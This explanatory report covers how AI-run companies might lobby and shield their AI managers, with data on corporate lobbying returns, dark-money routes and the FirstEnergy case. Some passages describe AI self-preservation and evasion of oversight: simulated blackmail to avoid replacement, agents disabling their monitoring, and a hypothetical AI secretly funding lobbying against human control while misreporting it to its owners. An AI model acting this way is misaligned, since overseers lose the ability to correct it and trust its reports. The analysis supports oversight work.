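Rivasseau built on a 2025 study in which Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails. In some versions, the model learned that another AI with different goals was about to replace it. In many cases it acted against the company to defend its original goal, sometimes through simulated blackmail. The company was the model's overseer, so this is a direct example of an AI threatening the people meant to check it, though only in a simulation designed to create that conflict.

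In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its safety monitoring and that the company had no satisfying explanation yet, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This counts as entrenchment because of its effect, but is not good evidence that the agents were trying to keep their position.

The motives can also be hard to separate. An AI with a five-year profit target can't meet it if the owners replace it in year two, so it might resist replacement just to meet the target.

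### Cheaper letters and comments

In 2023 John Nay, of Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, tested whether a language model could do a lobbyist's routine work. He gave GPT-3.5 summaries of bills and companies' descriptions of their businesses. The model assessed whether each bill might affect the company and, if so, drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor. Its assessments were correct in 75.1% of 485 cases, compared with 70.9% for always answering "no" and 52.2% for the model's immediate predecessor. The letters needed improvement. One, for the drug company Alkermes, supported a bill requiring the government to negotiate Medicare drug prices, which a human lobbyist for a drug company would probably have opposed.

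Nay worried mainly that people might check AI's lobbying letters less and less, until AI was nudging policy in directions nobody had chosen. This could happen even if the AI had no goals of its own. He also saw a benefit, since cheaper lobbying could help nonprofits and ordinary citizens compete with rich companies.

Newer models still tend to write generic comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulation from 2016 to 2026 and asked language models for feedback on proposed rules. Only 18–30% of the AI feedback matched comments from people. The AI feedback was broad, with fewer citations and less first-hand experience than the human comments. Most models agreed most with government and industry commenters and least with labor unions, even when told to adopt a particular persona. An AI-run company's comments could be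 much more specific, because its AI could draw on the company's own records.

Such comments can be worth writing. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies adopted the wording of about 11% of the comments matched to a revised provision and 26% of those matched to a newly added one. These figures may overstate the comments' influence, since an agency can arrive at the same wording independently. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

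Tran and colleagues also looked for signs of Wagner's information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry captures agencies through comments alone. But they mostly measured citations, and pages without citations can still overwhelm a small agency.

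Sending huge numbers of comments probably achieves little in federal rulemaking. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found mass comments had little measurable effect on final rules. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyze comments, so a company might gain more by learning what those tools pick out, especially if its own industry built them.

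In 2023, Britain's health department consulted the public on smoking and vaping. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that 76% of the responses came from bots. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), that was 90,835 of 118,756 responses, nearly all of them against restrictions on disposable vapes. The department excluded them and the ban went ahead. The researchers couldn't verify the department's classification or identify the sender. The bots only ticked boxes, so these weren't AI-written comments. All but two of the bots answered just three questions. AI could produce much more varied responses that are harder to filter out.

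Local officials may be easier to sway. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted on a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency expected the fees to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but more than 20,000 messages opposing this plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied said they knew nothing about the messages. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that in March 2026 state lawmakers asked for an investigation.

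GovTech ran the Los Angeles Times story that revealed this under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which goes further than the evidence. Insiders thought the messages almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances, and many residents who joined the meeting worried about the cost. It isn't clear how the campaign used AI, and the consultant behind it didn't answer questions about who had paid.

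### Persuasion, patience and numbers

An AI could also read all the public statements of a board's 12 members and write a different argument for each member. The comment studies don't measure whether this would work on officials. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. That suggests the most effective tailoring might be to give each official the figures they need, which would be hard to distinguish from being helpful.

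Human lobbyists get tired of lost causes and change jobs. An AI manager could make the same request every year for a decade and try again whenever the agency appointed someone new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models that keep working for longer also have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so this persistence has its own risks.

The advantage that Stigler saw in small groups might extend to large ones, because a thousand companies that run on copies of one AI could agree on a campaign as easily as five companies do now. Each could send a comment in its own words, like the swarm of sister companies that Hoel and Aguirre imagine. Spangher and colleagues limited the effect of mass campaigns by grouping near-identical comments, but that method would probably count the thousand companies' comments separately.

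### Employees who leak or refuse

A human-run company that breaks the law needs its employees to keep quiet. Suppose ten employees see evidence of fraud, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If AI replaces eight of them and never reports anything, the chance that the fraud stays secret rises to 0.9², or 81%.

Some AI models do refuse, as GPT-5.2 did in Rivasseau's test. But ten copies of one model will often make the same choice, unlike ten independent employees. That could help overseers if the model is honest, since the owners would have no copy willing to comply. The greater worry is that owners could test several models in advance and keep the most obedient one. Even a mixed team may not solve the problem, because the agents in Shen and colleagues' consultancy worked around the ones that objected.

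### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people to do the work and the thinking. In the US, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly have to make things people want.

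If AI does the work, workers have less influence over companies and citizens have less influence over governments. A strike doesn't hurt a company without workers, and a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need to keep its citizens satisfied. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to faster competitors that don't. The winners can then use their money to shape policy and public opinion, which helps them earn even more. Kulveit and colleagues believe people could end up permanently unable to direct resources or even meet their basic needs.

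Companies could gain more and more influence over regulators even if every AI manager did exactly what its owners asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

The claim that institutions serve people because they need their labor is questionable. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on their pensions and healthcare, partly because they vote and partly because younger people care about them. People's deliberate control over institutions may therefore survive the loss of their economic importance. A defender of the claim could reply that working people still pay for those pensions, and that no society has ever managed without workers. History can't settle the question because, as Kulveit and colleagues themselves say, nobody has seen what happens when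 institutions no longer depend on people's labor.

Another objection to the argument is that people who own AI-run companies would receive the profits and could spend them as they like, so the result might be extreme inequality rather than a loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich for a while through ownership or redistribution, but expect them to lose influence anyway because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for humans to oversee. The argument seems to depend mainly on this claim about oversight. If owners could reliably use other AI systems to check their AI managers, the argument would be much weaker, although people who own nothing would still have reason to worry.

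The theory is also hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues say that rapid growth could hide the loss of influence, so a prosperous economy wouldn't be evidence against the theory.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. They argue that it comes in degrees and that one group can have it while another doesn't. This definition offers a way to answer a more sweeping objection they mention to warnings about losing control, that humanity never had control and so can't lose it. A city that can close an unsafe restaurant today but not next year has lost some control, even if nobody ever controlled the whole economy. On their account, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone can be enough.

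### What makes AI easier to inspect

In other ways, AI makes an organization easier to oversee. Human managers can make a decision in conversation and leave no record, while software can log every message and action for investigators to search. Investigators can also copy an AI manager and run the copy through the same situation again. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times, which nobody could do with a real consulting firm. An investigator could also change one detail, such as whether an inspection is due, and see whether the AI behaves differently.

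In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its earlier tests had missed. It used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Because the failures appeared only once people were using the model for real work, a clean test result doesn't prove that an AI manager is safe.

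OpenAI could do all this because it controlled both the model and the records. A restaurant inspector can't read a company's AI logs without a legal right to them, and probably couldn't get through them without an AI's help. The inspector would also need a copy of the logs stored where the AI manager can't change it, because in Rivasseau's scenario the AI that watched the messages could also delete them.

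## How much companies lobby and what it earns them

An overseer who suspects that an AI-run company is lobbying to protect its AI manager first needs to know how much lobbying is normal. The US has unusually good data because a 1995 law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The data cover companies run by people, so a baseline for AI-run companies can only be inferred from them.

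### Who lobbies and how often

Most companies don't lobby, at least not directly. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, matched lobbying reports to the accounts of 3,260 listed US firms from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% lobbied at any time in those nine years, and 6.2% in a given year. Listed firms are large, so the share among all businesses must be much lower.

The firms that lobbied had average sales of $5.4 billion a year, compared with $1.4 billion for the rest. Size was a better guide to whether a firm lobbied than to how much it spent, since the correlation between sales and lobbying spending among firms that lobbied was only 0.28. The median firm spent $164,000 a year and the average was $475,000, because a few firms spent far more than the others. Ten firms accounted for 35% of the total. Microsoft spent the most, $58 million over the period, and four of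 the ten made drugs. Firms that did research spent a larger share of their lobbying money on patents and defense, while the others spent a larger share on energy and utilities.

A firm that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next, and the rate was above 80% in every major industry. In a typical year, 96% of lobbying spending came from firms that had also lobbied the year before. But 60% of the firms that kept lobbying reported a different set of issues from one year to the next.

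Kerr and colleagues found that lobbying in one year raised a firm's chance of lobbying the next by 44 percentage points, even after they controlled for the firm's lasting traits, such as being large or heavily regulated. Their method probably understates the effect. They attribute it to the cost of getting started. A new entrant has to find lobbyists, teach them its business and get to know legislators, and it would have to pay some of this cost again if it stopped lobbying and later returned.

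In 2004 the limit on H-1B visas, which let US firms hire skilled foreign workers, dropped sharply because an older law had expired. Kerr and colleagues also studied how 171 large firms that were likely to care about this change responded. Among the fifth that relied on the visas most, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 28% to 48% for firms that had already been lobbying on some issue, and stayed at zero for those that had not.

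An AI can read the lobbying rules and every legislator's voting record in an afternoon, so an AI-run firm might start lobbying with less preparation, though it would still take years to earn a legislator's trust. If AI makes it easy to start and stop lobbying, a firm's lobbying in one year will be a worse guide to its lobbying in the next.

### Why companies don't spend more

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, considering what government decisions are worth. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder updated the puzzle with newer figures on campaign contributions in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Defense firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense contracts.

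The sugar industry is an even more extreme example. One researcher estimated that a $3,000 contribution from sugar producers made a legislator almost certain to vote for the sugar subsidy in 1985. The subsidy passed the House by 267 votes to 146, and by this estimate it would have lost 203 to 210 without the contributions. The 64 extra votes would have cost $192,000 and saved a policy worth about $1.1 billion a year, or roughly $29,000 over five years for each dollar contributed.

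Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that anyone can earn returns like this, because if they could, other companies would rush to do the same. Yet 40% of the 500 largest US companies didn't even have a political action committee, the fund through which a company's managers can donate to candidates. Only 4% of the committees' contributions were at or near the legal limit of $10,000 per candidate, so the limit wasn't holding donors back.

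"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" also reviewed nearly 40 papers on whether contributions change how legislators vote. In about three out of four tests, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donor's wishes. In the paper's own analysis of House votes from 1978 to 1994, an extra $60,000 from business moved a member's score with the US Chamber of Commerce by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved it by more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when each legislator was compared only with his or her own record over time. The paper concluded that most donors give for the same reasons that people give to charity, and that companies give little because they get little in return.

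This is a good explanation for small campaign contributions, but it works less well for lobbying, on which companies spend far more. Votes are also a poor measure of what lobbyists achieve, because a lobbyist can get one sentence of a tax bill changed in committee without changing how legislators vote on the bill. The median company that lobbies spends $164,000 a year on it, which is still very little for a company with billions of dollars in sales.

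### What a dollar of lobbying earns

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying is $220 for every dollar spent. It comes from a tax break that Congress passed in 2004, which let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared the tax savings in companies' audited accounts with their spending on lobbying. A newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* puts the totals at more than $62 billion in savings for 93 companies, which had spent $283 million on lobbying.

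Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to estimate what an additional dollar of political spending earned. They measured how much each company had increased its political spending since the previous Congress, then predicted that increase from the company's reasons for wanting the tax break and the politics of the member of Congress to whom it had given the most. A company with a conservative ally should have needed to spend less, because the ally already favored tax cuts. They compared the predicted increase with the tax each company saved. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, roughly a seventh of the earlier figure.

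Even $32 is probably too high. Chen and colleagues say their method gives an upper bound, partly because companies may have lobbied for the tax break in earlier years too. Also, any company with profits abroad could use the break, even if it had never lobbied. A company's own lobbying could raise its savings only by making the law more likely to pass, which helped its competitors just as much. The companies with the most money abroad had the most to gain and probably lobbied hardest, so the figure may partly reflect what was at stake rather than what the lobbying achieved. Predicting the spending from an ally's politics avoids this problem only if those politics are unrelated to how much money the company keeps overseas.

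Other researchers look at effective tax rates, the share of profit that a company pays in tax. In *Lobbying and Taxes* (2009), Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons found that companies that lobbied more in one year tended to pay lower rates in the next. For a company that earns $100 million, a rate one percentage point lower saves $1 million, about six times what the median company that lobbied spent on lobbying. But a company that hires good lobbyists probably hires good tax accountants as well, so it is hard to tell which of them lowered the rate.

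Investors seem to think lobbying is valuable to firms. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* found that firms that lobbied more, relative to their assets, lost more stock market value around the time Congress tightened the lobbying rules in 2007.

In a 2016 study of energy bills, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, the economist Karam Kang found a far lower average return than $220. Kang's study included bills that failed, whereas the tax-break studies started from a law that passed. Companies also lobbied for the tax break at an unusually favorable time. A trade ruling had led Congress to repeal an export subsidy, and companies were competing over how Congress should use the money. Chen and colleagues say the repeal was expected to free about $50 billion.

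The method matters a lot. Suppose ten industries each spend $1 million lobbying for a tax break worth $100 million, and one of them succeeds.

- A study of the winner alone finds a return of $100 per dollar.
- A study of all ten finds $10, because the industries spent $10 million to win $100 million.
- If each industry would have had a 6% chance without lobbying, and lobbying raised it to 10%, the first $1 million bought 4 percentage points. That is worth $4 million, or $4 per dollar.
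- If a second $1 million would raise the chance only from 10% to 11%, it would earn $1 per dollar, and the industry has no reason to spend it.

These four numbers could all describe the same campaigns. The last one also helps explain Tullock's puzzle. Companies decide how much to spend based on what the next dollar would earn, so they can spend little even when the average return is high. The estimate of $32 for an *additional* dollar is therefore more puzzling than the $220 average, which is another reason to suspect that the $32 estimate is too high.

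An AI manager judged on profit wouldn't need returns anywhere near $220 per dollar spent to find lobbying attractive. If AI also made campaigns cheaper, the manager could afford more attempts that would probably fail. A 1% chance of a $20 million benefit is worth $200,000, which justifies a campaign that costs $100,000 but not one that costs $1 million. Officials might then see many more requests with little chance of success.

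### How fast normal spending can change

Companies that develop AI have rapidly increased their lobbying as governments have considered regulating them. People run these companies, so their spending is evidence about ordinary corporate lobbying, not about AI managers.

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies spent $3.17 million between them in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia.

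According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills that the companies could lobby on.

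Meta was already a heavy spender, and its spending changed much less. It spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). A company with a large lobbying operation can move its lobbyists to a new topic without spending more, as the firms that relied on H-1B visas may have done.

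Some of the increases have fairly clear causes. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its technology, and its lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 listed defense procurement and "acceptable use policy" among its topics. Nvidia's lobbying budget grew about sevenfold in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, while the White House was deciding whether the company could sell advanced chips to China.

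Oprysko (2026) reports in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that more than 100 companies hired lobbyists for the first time as conflicts over data centers, copyright and AI safety grew. By contrast, almost no new firms started lobbying after the cut in H-1B visas, possibly because a visa limit makes hiring harder, while AI rules could decide whether a startup has a business at all.

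### Looking for unusual spending

An analyst could use data like these to look for companies that lobby more than expected. The usual method is to predict each company's spending from its characteristics and then examine the residual, the part that the prediction doesn't explain. With invented numbers, a simple model might be:

predicted spending = B × √S × 1.25ⁿ

Here B is what a company in that industry with $1 billion in sales normally spends on lobbying, S is the company's sales in billions of dollars, and n is the number of pending rules that affect it. Suppose B is $200,000. A company with $4 billion in sales and one pending rule should then spend $200,000 × 2 × 1.25, or $500,000. If it spends $2 million, that is four times the predicted amount.

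Whether spending four times the model's prediction is suspicious depends on how accurate the model usually is. Lobbying varies a lot between similar companies, so suppose the model's typical error is a factor of two. Four times the prediction is then two typical errors too high, which would happen by chance for about 2% of companies if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Among 1,000 companies that lobby, the analyst would flag about 20 every year whose only unusual behavior was high spending.

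A larger problem is that a new law can produce the same spike as entrenchment. Suppose the company runs care homes with an AI manager, and the pending rule is a bill that would require a human to make all staffing decisions. The owners expect this to cost them $40 million a year, so they approve a $2 million campaign against it. At a second chain of the same size, the AI manager starts an identical campaign because the bill would reduce its own authority, and it tells the owners that the money is for routine compliance. The two companies have the same residual, but only the second AI has hidden the campaign from its owners. The first campaign is ordinary political activity, though it could also make the AI harder to correct.

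The model flags the first chain because it treats a bill that threatens the business like a minor rule about window locks. The obvious improvement is to account for how much each rule would cost the company, which some evidence supports. In an earlier version of their paper, Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2011) found that firms that already lobbied responded to a policy change according to how important the issue was to their business, not how much they had lobbied before. The improved model might predict $1.8 million for both chains. The analyst would then correctly stop suspecting the first chain, but would also stop suspecting the second.

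A bill about AI managers affects only companies that have them, so there might be no human-run chains facing the same costs to compare with the AI-run ones. The AI-run chains might also use copies of the same model and all respond in the same way.

The model can also become outdated. Anthropic spent more than four times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier, so an analyst relying on 2025 data would have flagged it, even though the company's public dispute with the government could explain the increase. An analyst who instead predicts each year's spending from the previous year's, because lobbying is so persistent, could miss gradual growth. An AI manager that raised its lobbying budget by 15% every year would quadruple it in ten years, and no single year would stand out.

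A large residual therefore gives an overseer reason to ask the owners whether they knew about the lobbying campaign and approved it. The residual is most informative when spending rises and no pending rule or dispute explains it. There could be other explanations, such as a fraud the company hopes to hide from regulators.

### What the reports leave out

A company can lobby without its spending showing up in lobbying reports. In the years that Kerr and colleagues studied, companies rounded their spending to the nearest $20,000 and didn't have to state it if they spent less than $10,000 in six months. This hardly mattered for human-run firms, because 95% of the reported yearly totals were above $32,000. It could matter much more for an AI-run company. An AI that writes letters for a few cents each could send a different one to every member of Congress every week without reaching the threshold.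 The company's reported spending might even fall as it lobbied more.

The law also defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client employs or hires. An AI system probably doesn't count as an individual, so a company whose AI made all its contacts with officials might have no lobbyist to register. This is an inference from the wording, which lawmakers chose long before an AI could write to officials.

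Lobbying reports list the topics a company lobbied on and sometimes the specific bills, but the company doesn't have to state its position. This makes it hard to tell a company that wants stricter oversight from one that wants less. The Project On Government Oversight notes that AI companies differ on this, with some favoring more regulation.

Federal lobbying reports do not cover contact with state and city officials, although many of the overseers an AI-run shop or café deals with are local. The AI agent Mona manages a café in Stockholm. If the café were in Chicago, its misleading emails about an alcohol license would not have appeared in any federal lobbying report.

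Separately from lobbying, AI developers and a few leading executives and investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of those groups don't disclose their donors.

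## Tracing political money through trade associations and nonprofits

Lobbying reports also omit money that a company gives to another group to spend on its behalf. Americans call political spending "dark money" when the public can't find out its original source. But the groups that handle this money file their own records, so an investigator can often trace parts of its route.

### Following one payment

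Suppose a company that runs care homes with an AI manager wants to defeat a member of Congress who has proposed requiring human managers. In January of an election year, it pays $1 million to a trade association, a group that companies in the same industry fund to represent them. No federal law requires the company to announce the payment. The association reports its own lobbying costs, but it has to name a member company only if that company pays more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively helps direct the lobbying.

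The association gives $800,000 of the money to a nonprofit. The usual choice is a "social welfare" group, or 501(c)(4), which may spend money on elections as long as that isn't its main purpose. The association must list this grant on its public tax return, but with the standard extension the return may not be due until a year after the election. The nonprofit's return shows how much it received but not from whom. Since 2020, these groups haven't had to give their donors' names even to the tax authority.

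The nonprofit then gives $500,000 to a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. A super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, but this one would name the nonprofit rather than the care-home company. Federal law forbids donating in someone else's name, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the company meant the others to pass its money along.

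Finally, the super PAC buys a television advertisement that names it as the sponsor. It also reports the cost and the candidate the advertisement opposes. If the nonprofit had instead bought an advertisement that attacked the bill without mentioning a candidate, it would not have had to report the purchase to the election authorities. It could also have paid a research institute whose expert told a federal agency that human managers don't make care homes safer. People who comment on federal rules don't have to disclose who funds their work, so the expert would look independent.

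The EU's transparency register covers more of this indirect work, including public campaigns and commissioned policy papers, if the aim is to influence EU institutions. A nonprofit on the register must name any donor whose gift exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of the nonprofit's budget. The research institute might therefore have to name the nonprofit that paid it, but not the company behind the nonprofit. Organizations supply the information themselves, and the register doesn't cover national elections.

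### How FirstEnergy paid for a law

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Akron, Ohio, used nonprofits to pay for a law that subsidized two nuclear plants. Much of what the public knows comes from the company's admissions in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. In 2016 the subsidiary that owned the plants was losing money, and FirstEnergy wanted the government to rescue it.

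Larry Householder, a state representative who wanted to become speaker of the Ohio House, controlled a 501(c)(4) called Generation Now. FirstEnergy paid it $1 million in 2017. The next year, the company started sending it money through a second nonprofit, Partners for Progress, which FirstEnergy executives had set up and registered in Delaware because outsiders would find it harder to learn about it there. Partners for Progress was independent on paper, but all its money came from FirstEnergy and two of its three directors were FirstEnergy lobbyists. In an internal presentation, the company explained that it preferred to give through such groups because they didn't have to disclose their donors.

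Householder used the money to support candidates who would vote for him as speaker, and he won the post in January 2019. In April he introduced House Bill 6, which included a bailout of about $1 billion for the plants. It also guaranteed FirstEnergy's local power companies fixed revenue based on 2018, a year of high electricity sales. The bill became law that July.

While the bill was pending, Generation Now ran advertisements supporting it. An executive at the subsidiary paying for them asked for a website with more blue skies and wind turbines. A FirstEnergy executive replied that the subsidiary was "just the bank for these spots" and would have to take the criticism if it changed the ads.

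Opponents then tried to force a referendum to repeal the law. The authorities said Householder's side spent $38 million on a dirty-tricks campaign to keep the question off the ballot (Fortune, 2024). Householder's backup plan was to pass another law calling the subsidy a tax, because Ohio doesn't allow referendums on taxes. He didn't need it because the opponents failed to collect enough signatures.

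By March 2020, FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had paid Generation Now more than $59 million. The last $2 million supported a proposal to change Ohio's term limits, which could have let Householder remain speaker for up to 16 more years. The change would have made it harder to replace him as an overseer after he had already helped the company.

### The payment to the regulator

FirstEnergy also paid the man who became its main state regulator. Sam Randazzo was a lawyer for a group of industrial electricity users that often opposed the company. From 2010 to January 2019, FirstEnergy paid more than $22 million to consulting companies he owned. The agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office describes a 2015 deal in which the industrial group dropped its opposition to a FirstEnergy pricing plan and Randazzo got a larger consulting fee.

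In December 2018, two FirstEnergy executives visited Randazzo at home. They discussed the payments remaining on his contract, which ran until 2024, and his interest in chairing the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio. Two weeks later FirstEnergy paid him the full $4,333,333 at once, though it had no legal duty to. He became chairman that spring. As chairman he helped with House Bill 6, and in November 2019 the commission canceled a 2024 review of FirstEnergy's prices that the company had expected to reduce its income.

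The payments almost came out before his appointment. The nuclear subsidiary had gone bankrupt, and a disclosure required by bankruptcy law, though not by lobbying or election law, showed that it had paid one of Randazzo's companies. The executives expected him to drop out, but the panel that nominates commissioners gave him the most votes anyway.

The executives also kept some of this from others at FirstEnergy. Randazzo's companies wrote their invoices in a way that avoided FirstEnergy's internal approval limits. After a meeting with him about the 2024 review, one executive told the other that nobody else at the company knew about it. The scheme served FirstEnergy's financial interests, but the people responsible for approving the payments couldn't judge whether the payments were worth the legal risk.

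### How investigators uncovered it

Tyler Fehrman, a worker on the referendum campaign, helped investigators by telling the FBI that Matt Borges, a lobbyist on Householder's side, had offered him money for inside information. Fehrman then recorded their conversations. Federal agents arrested Householder and Borges in July 2020. FirstEnergy later investigated itself, gave prosecutors information they could not otherwise have obtained, and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. Bank records could show where the money went, but the executives' text messages were much better evidence of what they expected in return.

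A federal jury convicted Householder and Borges in 2023. Householder is serving a 20-year sentence, and Borges was sentenced to five years. The Associated Press's *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker's and lobbyist's convictions* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court left both convictions in place in April 2026 and that Householder will seek a presidential pardon. Two other men pleaded guilty and are cooperating with investigators while they await sentencing. Randazzo and another defendant died by suicide before trial.

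The case against FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its former top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, is unresolved. Both deny wrongdoing. Their state trial over the Randazzo payment ended in March 2026, when the jury could not agree after nine days. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that a grand jury charged them again in June, on 22 counts. In July, the state's new attorney general expected the retrial to begin in the fall, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026). States Newsroom's *Utility executives reindicted on state bribery charges* reported that they also face a separate federal case, which had no trial date in June.

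The two sides at the trial disagreed on a major point, whether Randazzo counted as a public official when FirstEnergy paid him, since the governor had not yet appointed him. Jon Husted, a US senator and former lieutenant governor of Ohio, testified that Jones and Dowling were still pushing for someone else to get the job at the time. The defense describes the payment as a fee for ending Randazzo's contract, Signal Akron reports. The first jury didn't hear FirstEnergy's admissions, according to Canary Media. Proving that a particular person paid a bribe can therefore be hard, even with a company's confession, text messages and bank records.

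### Donations to charity

Few companies do anything like what FirstEnergy did, but many give to charity, and some of that giving seems to be political. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) studied the charitable foundations of large US companies. These foundations must publish their grants, so the researchers could match each grant to the member of Congress who represented the charity's district.

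Bertrand and colleagues found that when a representative joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that representative's district. The company's openly political donations followed the same pattern. Foundation giving to a district also fell for a short time after its representative left Congress. A district's need for food banks doesn't change when its representative changes committees, so these are fairly strong signs of a political motive. Nonprofits with a member of Congress on their board were four times as likely to receive grants as similar organizations. This is weaker evidence by itself, because a well-known charity may attract both politicians and donors.

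Bertrand and colleagues estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is about two and a half times what the companies' political action committees give and 35% of what the companies spend on federal lobbying. The estimate comes from statistical patterns and can't be used to identify which grants were political.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined what charities do after they receive corporate money, using foundations' grant records and public comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2015. Shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was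 more similar to the company's own comments.

The companies may only have funded groups that already agreed with them and could now afford to write a comment. Even so, an agency could be misled if it treated the company and the charity as independent sources. The last finding doesn't show that the grants influenced the agency, since a company may recruit more allies for arguments that were already likely to succeed.

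### AI companies in the 2026 elections

The AI industry's election spending totals more than $180 million by Campaign Legal Center's count. It is legal, and the public can partly trace it. As with the industry's lobbying, people made the spending decisions, and the donors disagreed about regulation.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that the network wants a single national framework for AI to replace state rules, and that it tries to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules. The industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China.

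A rival network called Public First supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections. A company may favor regulation because it thinks AI is dangerous, because stricter rules would burden its competitors more, or both, and donation records can't show which.

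The super PACs had to name their donors, which let reporters trace much of this money. The public knows about Anthropic's gift to the nonprofit because Anthropic announced it. The condition on that gift may restrict the nonprofit less than it seems to. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million and plans to spend $4 million of it on education about AI policy. If a donor gives $4 million for education only, the nonprofit can move its own $4 million to other work, including elections if its rules allow. The condition would matter more if the nonprofit would otherwise have spent nothing on education.

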